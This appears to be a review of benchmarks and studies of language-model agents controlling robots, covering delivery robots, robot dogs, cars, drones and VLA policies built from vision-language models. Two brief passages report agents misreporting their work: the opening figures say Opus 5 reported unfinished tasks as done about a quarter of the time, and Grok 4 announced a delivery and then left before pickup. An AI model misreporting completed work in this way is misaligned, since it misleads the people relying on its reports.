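When Astra reported success, it was right 95% of the time (54 of 57 reports). Opus 5 was right 73% of the time in either harness, so about one in four tasks it reported as finished was not. These figures exclude attempts in which the agent ran out of time or tool calls before giving a verdict. Lyu and colleagues used the same starting scene for all three attempts at a task, so the figures may differ in new scenes.

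### Agents as robot engineers

In all these tests, the agent operates a robot that somebody else has built and connected. In *RLE-BENCH* as a whole, Ma and colleagues also had agents do the engineering. The 51 tasks include training a humanoid to copy dance moves, writing software that tracks a partly hidden block, and designing a wheeled base that can carry different arms. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall scores among 11 combinations of model and harness. The models' scores were closer on training policies, which resembles ordinary machine-learning work, than on tasks that required them to interpret camera images and act on them. In the design task, most agents produced a base with a valid structure, but every model scored zero for stability when its base was tested with the arm that suited it worst. Agents that trained VLAs did well mainly on what they could measure.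 When the final test included disturbances they hadn't seen, success fell 19 points below their last practice score on one set of tasks and 41 points on another.

In *From Digital to Physical*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents develop policies for 32 simulated tasks in RoboCoach-Bench, first called EmboCoach-Bench. The agent writes training code, runs it, studies error messages, learning curves and descriptions of videos of the robot, then revises the code or returns to an earlier version. Averaged over seven models, the resulting policies succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 60% for the code that came with the simulators. When the models had to write the training code in one reply, without seeing any results, all seven averaged below 60%. Lei and colleagues describe many of the supplied programs as working but not optimal, so the 60% is not a limit on human ability.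 On four tasks with physical robots, the agents' policies succeeded in 68% of trials and the reference policies in 51%. A model that can't reliably move an arm by itself may therefore still use its software skill to produce a policy that can. The model's response time doesn't matter once training is over, because the finished policy controls the robot.

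## Tests on physical robots: delivery, a robot dog and a drone

Nearly all the robot scores so far come from simulators. In 2025 and 2026, three series of tests put language models in charge of physical machines: a wheeled robot that delivers butter, a robot dog that fetches a ball, and a drone that follows a person through an office. All three are commercial products whose own software handles the lowest level of control, such as keeping the dog upright and the drone in the air. The models had to decide where the machine should go, or write a program to decide it.

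### Passing the butter

Companies often use a language model to plan a robot's actions and a pretrained policy to control its movements. The language model tends to be small. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, uses one with 7 billion parameters. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well the largest models plan, using a robot simple enough to need no pretrained policy.

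The robot, a TurtleBot 4, has wheels, a tray, a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. Its software maps the building, plans routes and avoids obstacles. The model picks one action at a time, such as driving a certain distance, turning, going to a point on the map, taking a photo, waiting, docking at the charger or messaging somebody in the office. After each movement, the model receives new pictures and an updated map.

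In the full delivery, the robot goes to the kitchen for the butter, waits for confirmation, takes the butter to a marked desk, asks the user to pick it up and returns to its charger, all within 15 minutes. Five other tasks test parts of this job. Each model attempted each task five times, and the table gives the number of successes.

| Model | Find the packages | Pick out the butter | Notice the user has moved | Wait for the pickup | Plan a long route | Full delivery | All 30 runs |
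|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

Three people operated the robot through a web page with the same tools as the models, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand, and averaged 95%. The gap between people and models is far too large to be chance, but the order of the top few models is uncertain because only three runs separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from GPT-5. All six models date from 2025 and have successors, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do in the same office.

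GPT-5 and Grok 4 each completed two of five full deliveries, although neither ever noticed that the user had moved or completed the long route when these tasks were tested separately. The long-route task limits each movement to four metres, so the model has to break the trip into stages, but the full delivery has no such limit. Sharrock and colleagues originally applied the limit to the full delivery too, but the models got stuck so early that the later parts of the delivery went untested.

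Few of the failures came from imprecise movement. On the long route, the models picked points along a straight line towards the kitchen that passed through walls. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded three times, apparently by luck, when its failed attempts let the robot drift round a corner to within four metres of the kitchen. In the waiting task, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, and six seconds later it left for its charger.

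The waiting task may be unfair, though. The model's standing instructions were to ask questions only when necessary because everyone was busy, and the request was to deliver the butter and go back to charge, so leaving promptly could reasonably count as obeying. People had trouble with the task too. Sharrock and colleagues give the human success rate as 67% in the results and 50% in the discussion of limitations. The task of noticing an absent user is better evidence of a weakness in the models, because every person passed and every model failed all five times.

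Some failures involved movement. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag of groceries it was looking for, but it turned too far when trying to get a better view, turned back too far, got lost and gave up. In early tests, a model sent the robot down a flight of stairs. Once the instructions mentioned that the robot had wheels, the models began to avoid stairs, but one still drove the robot over the edge while moving closer to photograph some stairs as a warning. That accident would not have happened in a simulator that carries out every movement exactly.

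Hardware can also fail in ways that no command can fix. During development, the charging dock broke while the battery was running down, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept trying to dock. After about twenty attempts, it was writing pages of mock error logs, a therapy session and lyrics for a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with newer models, which only used more capital letters and emojis.

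### A model tuned for robots

Gemini ER 1.5 is a version of Google's Gemini with extra training in reasoning about physical space. It completed 8 of its 30 runs, compared with 12 for the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ranked fourth of the six models. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training doesn't improve performance on their tasks.

The data support only the weaker conclusion that the robot-tuned model, Gemini ER 1.5, had no advantage large enough to make it the obvious choice for an office robot in 2025. A difference of four runs in 30 could easily be chance, and the two models may not share a starting point. Google doesn't disclose which Gemini model it tuned, and Gemini ER 1.5 responds about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. If it was tuned from Flash, the fair comparison would be with Flash, which wasn't in the test. Three of Gemini ER 1.5's five failed deliveries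 also came from asking too many clarifying questions, which is a fault of conversation rather than spatial reasoning.

A later test, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, points to the same conclusion. Agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments, using about 20 photos of each. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 ranks 32nd of 34 models, two places below the general model Gemini 3 Flash. Drawing plans from photos is only one of the skills a robot planner needs, but embodied training might be expected to improve it.

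### Eight people, two robot dogs and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) started as a test of people. In August 2025, eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in a warehouse trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. A random draw split them into two teams of four, one with access to Claude Opus 4.1 and the other with only the internet.

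The teams first steered the dog with the manufacturer's hand controller, mostly to become familiar with it. They then had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar, write a control program and use the program to steer the dog as it brought the ball back to a patch of artificial grass. Finally, they had to write a program that made the dog find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

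Team Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Team Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the hardware. There are several ways to connect to this robot, and there is a lot of information about them online, some of it wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, discarded the easiest method and was still stuck at lunch. The organisers then gave it a hint, but it got lidar data only near the end of the day.

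After connecting to the robot, the team without Claude was faster at writing the control program and plotting the robot's position. The comparison somewhat favors that team, because its program showed the operator occasional still images, while Team Claude's showed live video. But Team Claude also lost time because it had too many options. Its members tried several plotting methods in parallel, and when one worked except for flipped coordinates, they switched to another, failed with it, and then returned to fix the first.

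In two incidents, ordinary programming decisions went wrong when a robot carried them out. Team Claude programmed its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to catch the robot and switch it off. The same team trained its ball detector to look for green, and it stopped working when somebody put the green ball on green artificial grass. People made both decisions, but an agent working alone could easily make them too.

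The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't show how much Claude helps people in general. One member who happened to know the right connection method could have reversed the result. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so taking it away probably slowed them more than it would slow other people.

### Claude alone with the robot dog

Before the original experiment, Anthropic had checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks by itself, but it got stuck trying to connect to the robot dog. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (June 2026) gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 in three trials, running it in Claude Code at its maximum effort setting. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task.

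| | Four tasks that both teams completed | Five tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Not completed | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, the model was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without. But it chose an outdated method for detecting objects and had to work around it, which is probably why one of the three attempts to find the ball took much longer than the others.

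The small samples weaken the finding about reliability more than the one about speed. Even if a different group of people had worked four times as fast, the model would still have been well ahead. But a model with a true success rate of only 37% would succeed in all three trials about 5% of the time, so three successes can't show that the model would connect to the dog nearly every time. The trials also used only one type of robot, and one with poorer documentation might have delayed the model as well as the people.

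Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.1 is a better measure of progress than the comparison with people. Opus 4.1 couldn't get past the connection alone, while Opus 4.7 needed minutes. That is a clear improvement on a physical robot, although the first check was informal. Newer Claude models had also scored higher on Berman and colleagues' composite of robot tasks.

Ilie and colleagues write that the gain was "not the result of a concerted effort" to improve robotics skills, and attribute it to general scaling. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic doesn't publish what it trains on, and the company has some interest in the idea that its models acquire new skills unprompted. The claim is still believable, because the tasks that became so much faster are mostly programming. Anthropic trains its models heavily on coding, and finding the right library, reading documentation and fixing a failed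 connection are the same work for a robot dog as for a printer. If true, the claim is good evidence that software skill carries over to the software part of robotics, but much weaker evidence that the same training improves control of a robot's body.

### Why the ball didn't come back

In the last task, Opus 4.7 did about as well as the people who had reached it in 2025. Its program walked the dog round behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but it controlled the pushes poorly, and the ball didn't reach it.

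The earlier tasks suit a coding agent because the robot can stand still while the agent works. A picture either arrives from the camera or doesn't, so it is immediately clear whether the code worked. A failed attempt takes a few seconds and changes nothing. Even detecting the ball only requires analysing images, and the agent can test new versions of its program on the same image repeatedly.

A ball keeps rolling after the dog has touched it. If it lies five metres from home and a push sends it 10 degrees off course, it will miss by about 0.9 metres (5 × tan 10°), and the next push has to start from wherever it stops. The program has to track where the ball is heading, relate the error to the push that caused it, and adjust the next push. Engineers call this a closed loop, because the result of each action feeds into the next one. Ilie and colleagues note that people learned to make these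 adjustments with the hand controller after some practice.

A researcher with more experience in robotics wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot isn't the obstacle. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could do the same with more time and a better harness, and they may well be right. The agent had written a kind of control loop but lacked a good way to tune it, which takes many pushes with a real ball or a simulator that models rolling accurately.

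### Slow corrections and fast ones

Models released a few months later could correct a machine's path if the machine moved slowly enough. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler had models drive a Toyota Corolla round a course of cones, one command at a time, while a human supervisor stood by to brake. The score is the share of the course the car completes while staying within four metres of the centreline. A model gets up to three attempts within a single conversation, so it can learn from the earlier ones.

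GPT-6 Astra covered 49% of the course on its first attempt and all of it on the second. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 9%, 10% and then 45%. Both models did better after practice, as Astra and Opus 5.5 had with the wire loop in the embodied exam. But Ramabadran and colleagues report only one series of attempts for each model, so the difference between them could be due to luck.

Astra's complete run covered 135 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds. Its average speed was 0.4 metres per second, less than a third of normal walking speed, and the course had a generous margin on both sides. A car also stays in place when it stops. These conditions give the model time to observe, reason and make corrections, which a rolling ball doesn't.

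Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which Astra used robot arms to put a red block into a bowl, succeeding in 19 of 20 attempts, and to fit a round puzzle piece into its recess, succeeding in only 2 of 20. The puzzle piece was harder because it needed small adjustments as it touched the edge of the recess, whereas the block could be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl. In these tests, Astra chose the hand positions and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. When Astra directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands per second, the robot ran for only about five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

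These results suggest that how fast and precise a task's corrections must be matters more than whether the task needs corrections at all. A model can steer a slow car itself, but when it has to leave the steering to a program, its success depends on how well it can test that program beforehand.

### A drone in five parts

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* did provide a way to test programs beforehand. The goal was to have a commercial drone find and follow a particular person in an office, which could be useful for search and rescue or for spying on a colleague. The companies chose this task partly because it had both kinds of use, and they wanted early warning of what models could do.

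Andon Labs, which also built the butter test, divided the job into five sub-tasks and reproduced each in software to make a benchmark called Drone-Bench. The agent has to build a map of the office from video, locate the drone on that map, fly from room to room, recognise the person in the camera image, and keep the drone near them as they move. It writes a program to do each sub-task. Controlling the drone directly would be too slow to follow someone who is walking.

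The first, second and fourth sub-tasks are calculations on images, so they resemble ordinary software work. Flying between rooms and following a person need continuous correction, because the drone doesn't move exactly as commanded and the person moves.

Andon Labs' staff set the standard by writing their own programs with the help of coding agents. Together, those programs completed the whole job on the real drone. A model passes a sub-task if its program does at least as well as the staff's program for that sub-task. The staff know AI well but aren't full-time roboticists, so an expert in drones could probably do better.

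Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every sub-task. They did best at detecting and following the person and worst at building the map and finding the drone's position on it. Fable 5, the best of the 15, passed every sub-task except map-building, where the best score was about 47% of the standard.

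Following a person was among the easiest parts, although it needs constant correction. Unlike pushing a ball, it involves no contact, and the error is visible in every picture as the distance between the person and the middle of the frame. In one run, Fable 5 built a rough two-dimensional simulation of the task and used it to remove simple bugs before submitting its program. In another, it used the lines between the floor tiles to work out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees.

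A model that controls a drone directly faces different problems, such as judging when to stop. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* tested nine models that flew simulated drones by choosing each movement. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, came close enough to the target in 90% of its approaches but turned only 35% into successes, because it declared its arrival too early or never. This judgment matters little in Drone-Bench, where the program keeps following its target.

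### The best run and the average run

Anthropic and Andon Labs looked at ten runs of each model. Fable 5 reached the standard in at least one run on four of the five sub-tasks, but its average score reached the standard on only three. Across the models, average performance trailed the best runs by about six months.

Picking the best of ten runs makes an unreliable skill look dependable. If a model meets the standard in one run out of five, the chance that at least one of ten runs meets it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Someone who asks for a single program and flies the drone with it has only a 20% chance of getting one that meets the standard.

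The best run is the more useful figure if the user can tell good programs from bad ones before the flight. With a simulator like Drone-Bench, an operator can generate ten programs and keep the best, so a patient user would get a result close to the best run. Without a simulator, the operator can only test a program by flying it, and the average is the better guide. Resets gave Astra the same advantage in the embodied exam, where they greatly raised its success.

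Bloj (2026) reported in September, in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the benchmark, beating the human-and-AI standard on all five sub-tasks. Anthropic and Andon Labs had expected something like this because only the map was missing. If they had scored the whole job as a single pass or fail, the models would have appeared to make no progress until one succeeded.

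### In software and in flight

Of the three series, only Project Pilot tested the same model on the same job both in software and on a physical machine.

| Sub-task | Claude Fable 5 in software (best run) | On the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Build a map | Well below the standard | The map contained errors |
| Find the drone's position | Passed | Errors from the map carried over |
| Fly between rooms | Passed | Failed |
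| Detect the person | Passed | Better than the standard |
| Follow the person | Passed | Better than the standard |

The flight ended at a wall that the model's map showed as a doorway. Anyone who had seen only the software score for flying between rooms would have expected the flight to succeed. In software, a model can pass the later sub-tasks even if it is bad at the first, but in flight each program depends on the previous one's output. A wrong map is especially harmful because it spoils every flight that relies on it.

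Together, the five software scores predicted the outcome well. They identified the map as the weakness, which is where the trouble began, and correctly predicted the results for detecting and following. Andon Labs' own programs were a second match, since they set the standard in software and also worked in the air. This agreement shows that a simulator built for a particular job can be accurate. It doesn't show that simulated scores generally hold up on hardware, because it covers only two sets of programs in one office, with slow flights and few people. A flight with GPT-6 Astra's programs would be a stricter test, because its software scores predict success at every step.

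The other two series include no such check. Sharrock and colleagues used a physical robot because they considered simulations a poor guide to messy surroundings and social situations, and they had no simulated version to compare it with. Project Fetch had no simulated version either, since it took place entirely in the warehouse. The closest evidence comes from Berman and colleagues, who saw a physical robot dog make the same kinds of navigation error as the simulated one but did not count the errors.

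Simulated and physical results currently seem to differ most on fitting parts together. Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, controlling a simulated humanoid, fitted a part fully onto a cart in all ten scenes, while the older GPT-6 Astra, controlling a physical arm, fitted the puzzle piece only twice in 20 attempts. The newer model had practised its task beforehand, and the robots and parts were different, so simulation can't explain the whole gap. Some simulated tasks were also hard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 overall and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no laundry reached the washing machine.

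## Language models as the starting point for trained robot policies

In the tests described so far, language models controlled robots by writing commands or programs, which a harness carried out. Researchers can also take a model's weights, the numbers it learned from text and pictures, and train them further on recordings of robots until the network produces movements instead of words. This produces a VLA, the kind of pretrained policy that general models supervised in Berman and colleagues' tests. A VLA usually writes nothing, so it needs no harness, and what the original model learned can help only through the weights.

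### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

A VLA starts from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes pictures. *SACQ* (2026) divides a typical VLA into a vision encoder, a projector, a language backbone and an action head. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, built a particularly simple version. Given a camera picture and the instruction "pick up cube", it works like this:

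1. The vision encoder turns each patch of the picture into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. The projector converts these vectors to the size that the language backbone uses.
2. A lookup table, the word embeddings, turns each piece of the instruction into a vector of the same size.
3. The backbone processes all the vectors in one sequence, with an extra vector at the end called the action query.
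4. In a chatbot, the output at the last position would predict the next word. Here the action head, a small network, turns it into a chunk of 4 or 10 movements. Each movement consists of seven numbers, for the change in the hand's position and orientation and for the gripper.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

In short,

actions = head(VLM([picture, instruction, query])).

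The network learns by imitation. For each picture in a recorded demonstration, training compares the predicted movement â with the demonstrator's movement a and adjusts the weights to reduce

‖a_pos − â_pos‖² + BCE(a_grip, â_grip),

where the first term is the squared error in the hand's movement and the second (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty for wrongly predicting whether the gripper is open or closed.

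Many VLAs have a larger action head that generates the chunk from random noise, using a method called flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk A with noise ε to get (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1, and the head learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To act, the head starts from pure noise and takes a few steps, each in the direction it predicts.

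*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that two leading VLAs, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, depend on the backbone to match words to objects and have no separate part for this.

### Nine starting points under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better vision-language model (VLM) makes a better robot policy. They compared nine open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. To turn each model into a policy, they added parts that made up less than 1% of the network. Every policy received one small image at a time and no joint readings. They trained all the weights in each policy and used the same training settings throughout.

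The experiments used three simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, the policy trains in three versions of a scene and then attempts sequences of five tasks in a fourth version that looks different. In SimplerEnv, it trains on recordings of a real arm and attempts four tasks in simulation. Libero-Long has ten long tasks from LIBERO.

| Starting model | Calvin (average tasks completed, out of 5) | SimplerEnv | Libero-Long |
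|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

Models' general scores, which came mostly from questions about pictures, correlated positively with their robot scores on the Calvin benchmark (0.84) but negatively on SimplerEnv (−0.36) and Libero-Long (−0.19). Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin, first on SimplerEnv and second on Libero-Long.

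These correlations are less informative than they look. With only nine models, the 95% confidence intervals for the two negative correlations extend up to about 0.4 and 0.5, so a moderate positive relation is still possible. The general scores also aren't fully comparable. PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 had been evaluated on fewer and more specialised tests than the Qwen models, so the team used its own judgement to lower their scores. The high correlation on Calvin may mostly reflect the gap between the six Qwen models and the other three. The four sizes of Qwen3-VL make a cleaner comparison, and their success did not rise steadily with size on any of the three benchmarks.

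Other researchers found a clearer benefit from stronger models. In *VLANeXt Family* (2026), Wu, Liao and colleagues used a larger action head and scored 69.8% on one part of LIBERO with PaliGemma, 90.0% with Qwen3-VL 2B and 95.8% with Qwen3-VL 4B. They suggest that the small head in VLM4VLA couldn't make use of what the stronger models had learned. This may be right, but a large head isn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues gave PaliGemma π₀'s flow-matching head, it scored the same on Calvin as with their small head. In *StarVLA-α* (2026), going from 2 to 4 billion parameters raised success on SimplerEnv's four tasks from 52.1% to 70.2%, but going to 8 billion added only 1.3 points.

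### What the earlier training contributes

Robot policies performed far better when they started from a trained vision-language model than from random weights. Without the earlier training, the policy built on Qwen2.5-VL 7B completed an average of 1.77 tasks on Calvin instead of 4.06, and its success rate on SimplerEnv fell from 47% to 18%. The success rate of the policy built on PaliGemma 1 fell from 55% to 15% on SimplerEnv.

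This doesn't show that the benefit comes from language skill, because the pretraining included pictures as well as text. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) found a similar advantage with a backbone from a video generator. The policy completed 97% of LIBERO tasks with the pretrained backbone and 71% with a randomly initialized one.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a VLM makes a better robot policy if it is first trained on questions about robots and space, such as which of two objects is closer. They tried seven kinds of extra training, and all seven resulting policies scored slightly lower on Calvin than policies built from the unmodified models, by 0.01 to 0.18 tasks. One set of questions, drawn from real robot recordings, improved the model's answers on that set's own test by 60%, but the policy's score fell from 3.86 to 3.76. The extra training clearly didn't help, though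 the losses are too small to show that it does harm.

Training on movements helps. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to write different kinds of text before acting. Stating the goal lowered the success rate by 1.2 points from a baseline of 19.0%, while describing the hand's next movement raised it by 4.1 points. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), further training the backbone for robot control added 7.6 to 21.4 points, with the action head and later training kept the same.

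### Seeing for conversation and seeing for control

To find out which part of a VLM limits the policy, Zhang and colleagues froze one part at a time, so that robot training couldn't change it.

| Starting model (SimplerEnv) | All parts trained | Vision encoder frozen | Word embeddings frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 48% | 24% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47% | 26% | 49% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 55% | 13% | 52% |

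They conclude that vision is the bottleneck and language matters less. The results in the table alone don't establish this, because the word embeddings are only the lookup table from step 2, and the much larger network that processes the words continued to be trained in every condition.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The team first trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict a real arm's movements from real pictures, then built a policy from it with the vision encoder frozen. When the first stage trained only the language part, the policy scored 28.0%, about the same as without that stage (27.6%). When it also trained the vision encoder, the policy scored 45.7%. Because the first stage used real pictures, unfamiliarity with simulated ones can't fully explain the lower scores. A vision encoder trained to support conversation apparently leaves out details that a robot hand needs, such as exactly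 where an edge is.

### The right object but a failed grasp

Fang, Zhang and colleagues tested how well VLAs handle situations outside their robot training in *From Intention to Execution* (2025). Their 50 simulated tasks include unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and distracting clutter. They recorded whether the gripper ever came near the right object, whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task.

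| Policy | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ design, PaliGemma plus one robot data set | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| π₀ with broader robot training | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base (not built on a VLM) | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models help robots choose sensible actions, but that the robots often can't carry them out. This resembles the gap in *ICLWorld*, where GPT-6 Astra almost always had the rule right but seldom completed the robot task.

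The first column probably overstates how well the policies understood their instructions. If a scene contains only a carrot and a plate, a policy can approach the carrot without using the instruction. When the instruction described the object indirectly and the scene contained distractors, the four VLAs approached the right object in only 39–56% of attempts. The best policy's success fell from 63% to 39% when the instruction mentioned an object that the robot should not use. PaliGemma had handled questions about such instructions fairly well before its robot training, so the policies built on it either lost some of this understanding or failed to use it.

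### A policy that never saw the instruction

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) compares two vision-language-action models (VLAs) of the same design, both based on Qwen3-VL 4B. One was trained normally, and the other was trained with the instructions hidden, so that it could learn only from pictures.

| Benchmark | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tabletop tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
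| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | Near 0% |

On RoboCasa, the policy without instructions scored only 3.2 points below the normal one, a difference that could be chance with 50 attempts per task. It did so well because the scene is enough to identify the task. If a can next to an open drawer always comes with the instruction "put the can in the drawer" in training, the policy doesn't need the instruction.

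Lian and colleagues express this with information theory. Let v be the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the picture is known, and I(ℓ; a | v) is how much the action then depends on the instruction. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

If each scene has only one task, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and the instruction gives the policy no additional information. If a scene has ten equally likely tasks, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy that can't read the instruction should succeed about one time in ten. The policy scored 9.8% on LIBERO Goal, which has ten tasks and reuses the same scene for different tasks.

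A high score on RoboCasa, or on the other three parts of LIBERO, is therefore very weak evidence that a policy understands language, even though every task comes with an instruction. Lian and colleagues go further, writing that standard VLAs often ignore language. Their own results limit this claim, because the normally trained policy could not have scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal without using the instruction. Evaluators could check any benchmark the same way, by reporting the score of a policy that never received the instructions.

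A policy can also respond to words without understanding them. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T N1.6 always chose correctly when the instruction gave a position, such as top or bottom, but only 5% of the time when it gave a colour, where guessing would have scored 50%. The policy had learned to move down whenever it read "red", wherever the red object was. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found that VLAs often reach for where an object stood during training, even after it has moved.

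Lian and colleagues address this by rewarding the network during training when its internal plan for the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the picture alone does. This raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, and successes with a physical arm that picked up vegetables from 71 to 97 out of 120. It also helped preserve the model's ability to converse, whereas after ordinary robot training the same VLM answered a mathematics problem with gibberish.

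### From small retrained models to large general ones

These results are weak evidence of how well a software agent such as GPT-6 Astra will control a robot. The general scores in VLM4VLA came from answering questions, not from completing software tasks. Retraining also removes much of what makes an agent useful, since most VLAs can't write a program, read an error message or plan in words. The typical failures differ too. Li and colleagues' agent based on GPT-6 usually chose the object named in the instruction. The pretrained policies seldom did, although most of them could move reliably. Like the tests of agents, however, these results indicate that a model's answers to questions about pictures are a poor guide to how well it will act.

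Findings from small models may not hold for large ones, even among vision-language-action (VLA) models. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze models with 2 to 552 billion parameters and trained the same large action head on each. The LIBERO-PRO benchmark tests LIBERO policies with changed objects and surroundings.

| Starting model | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa (100 demonstrations per task) |
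|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 32B | 94.0% | 30.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 552B | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% |

Among models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models did not consistently do better on LIBERO-PRO or RoboCasa, much as in VLM4VLA. The 552-billion-parameter model did clearly better on both, but size may not be the reason, because it also came from a different developer and gave the action head more than twice as many vectors per observation. On a physical robot, the 552-billion-parameter model plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for Cosmos-Reason2 2B. Chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The backbone of π₀.₅, a much smaller model that had already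 been trained on robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10.

All of these policies kept their vision encoders frozen, although freezing the encoder cut success on SimplerEnv by roughly half or more in VLM4VLA. A large action head can apparently recover much of the detail that a small one misses, so the vision bottleneck may be partly due to VLM4VLA's simple design.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did poorly as a robot agent in the embodied exam, but its weights were the best of the six starting points for a trained robot policy. As a trained policy, it learned from demonstrations of the tasks and needed about 0.2 seconds per chunk of movements, compared with several seconds for a written reply. A model's low score as a robot agent therefore doesn't mean that its weights are a poor basis for a robot policy. Only the developers of the strongest software agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude, can test whether those models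 would make even better starting points, because their weights aren't public.

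## Whether progress in software predicts progress in robotics

Newer general models have mostly outperformed older ones on robot tasks as well as in software. In tests by Ilie and colleagues, a newer Claude took minutes to finish robot dog tasks that its predecessor couldn't begin alone. Anthropic found that newer models supervise pretrained policies better. Only two months after GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high on physical two-armed robots. The direction of progress has therefore carried over so far, but predicting capable household robots by a certain year from the rapid improvement of coding agents also requires an assumption about how fast robotics will improve.

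A gap between software and robot scores at one moment doesn't show whether robots will catch up in two years or in twenty. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that AI agents failed roughly one attempt in three. According to Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026), the same index found that robots failed about 88% of household tasks.

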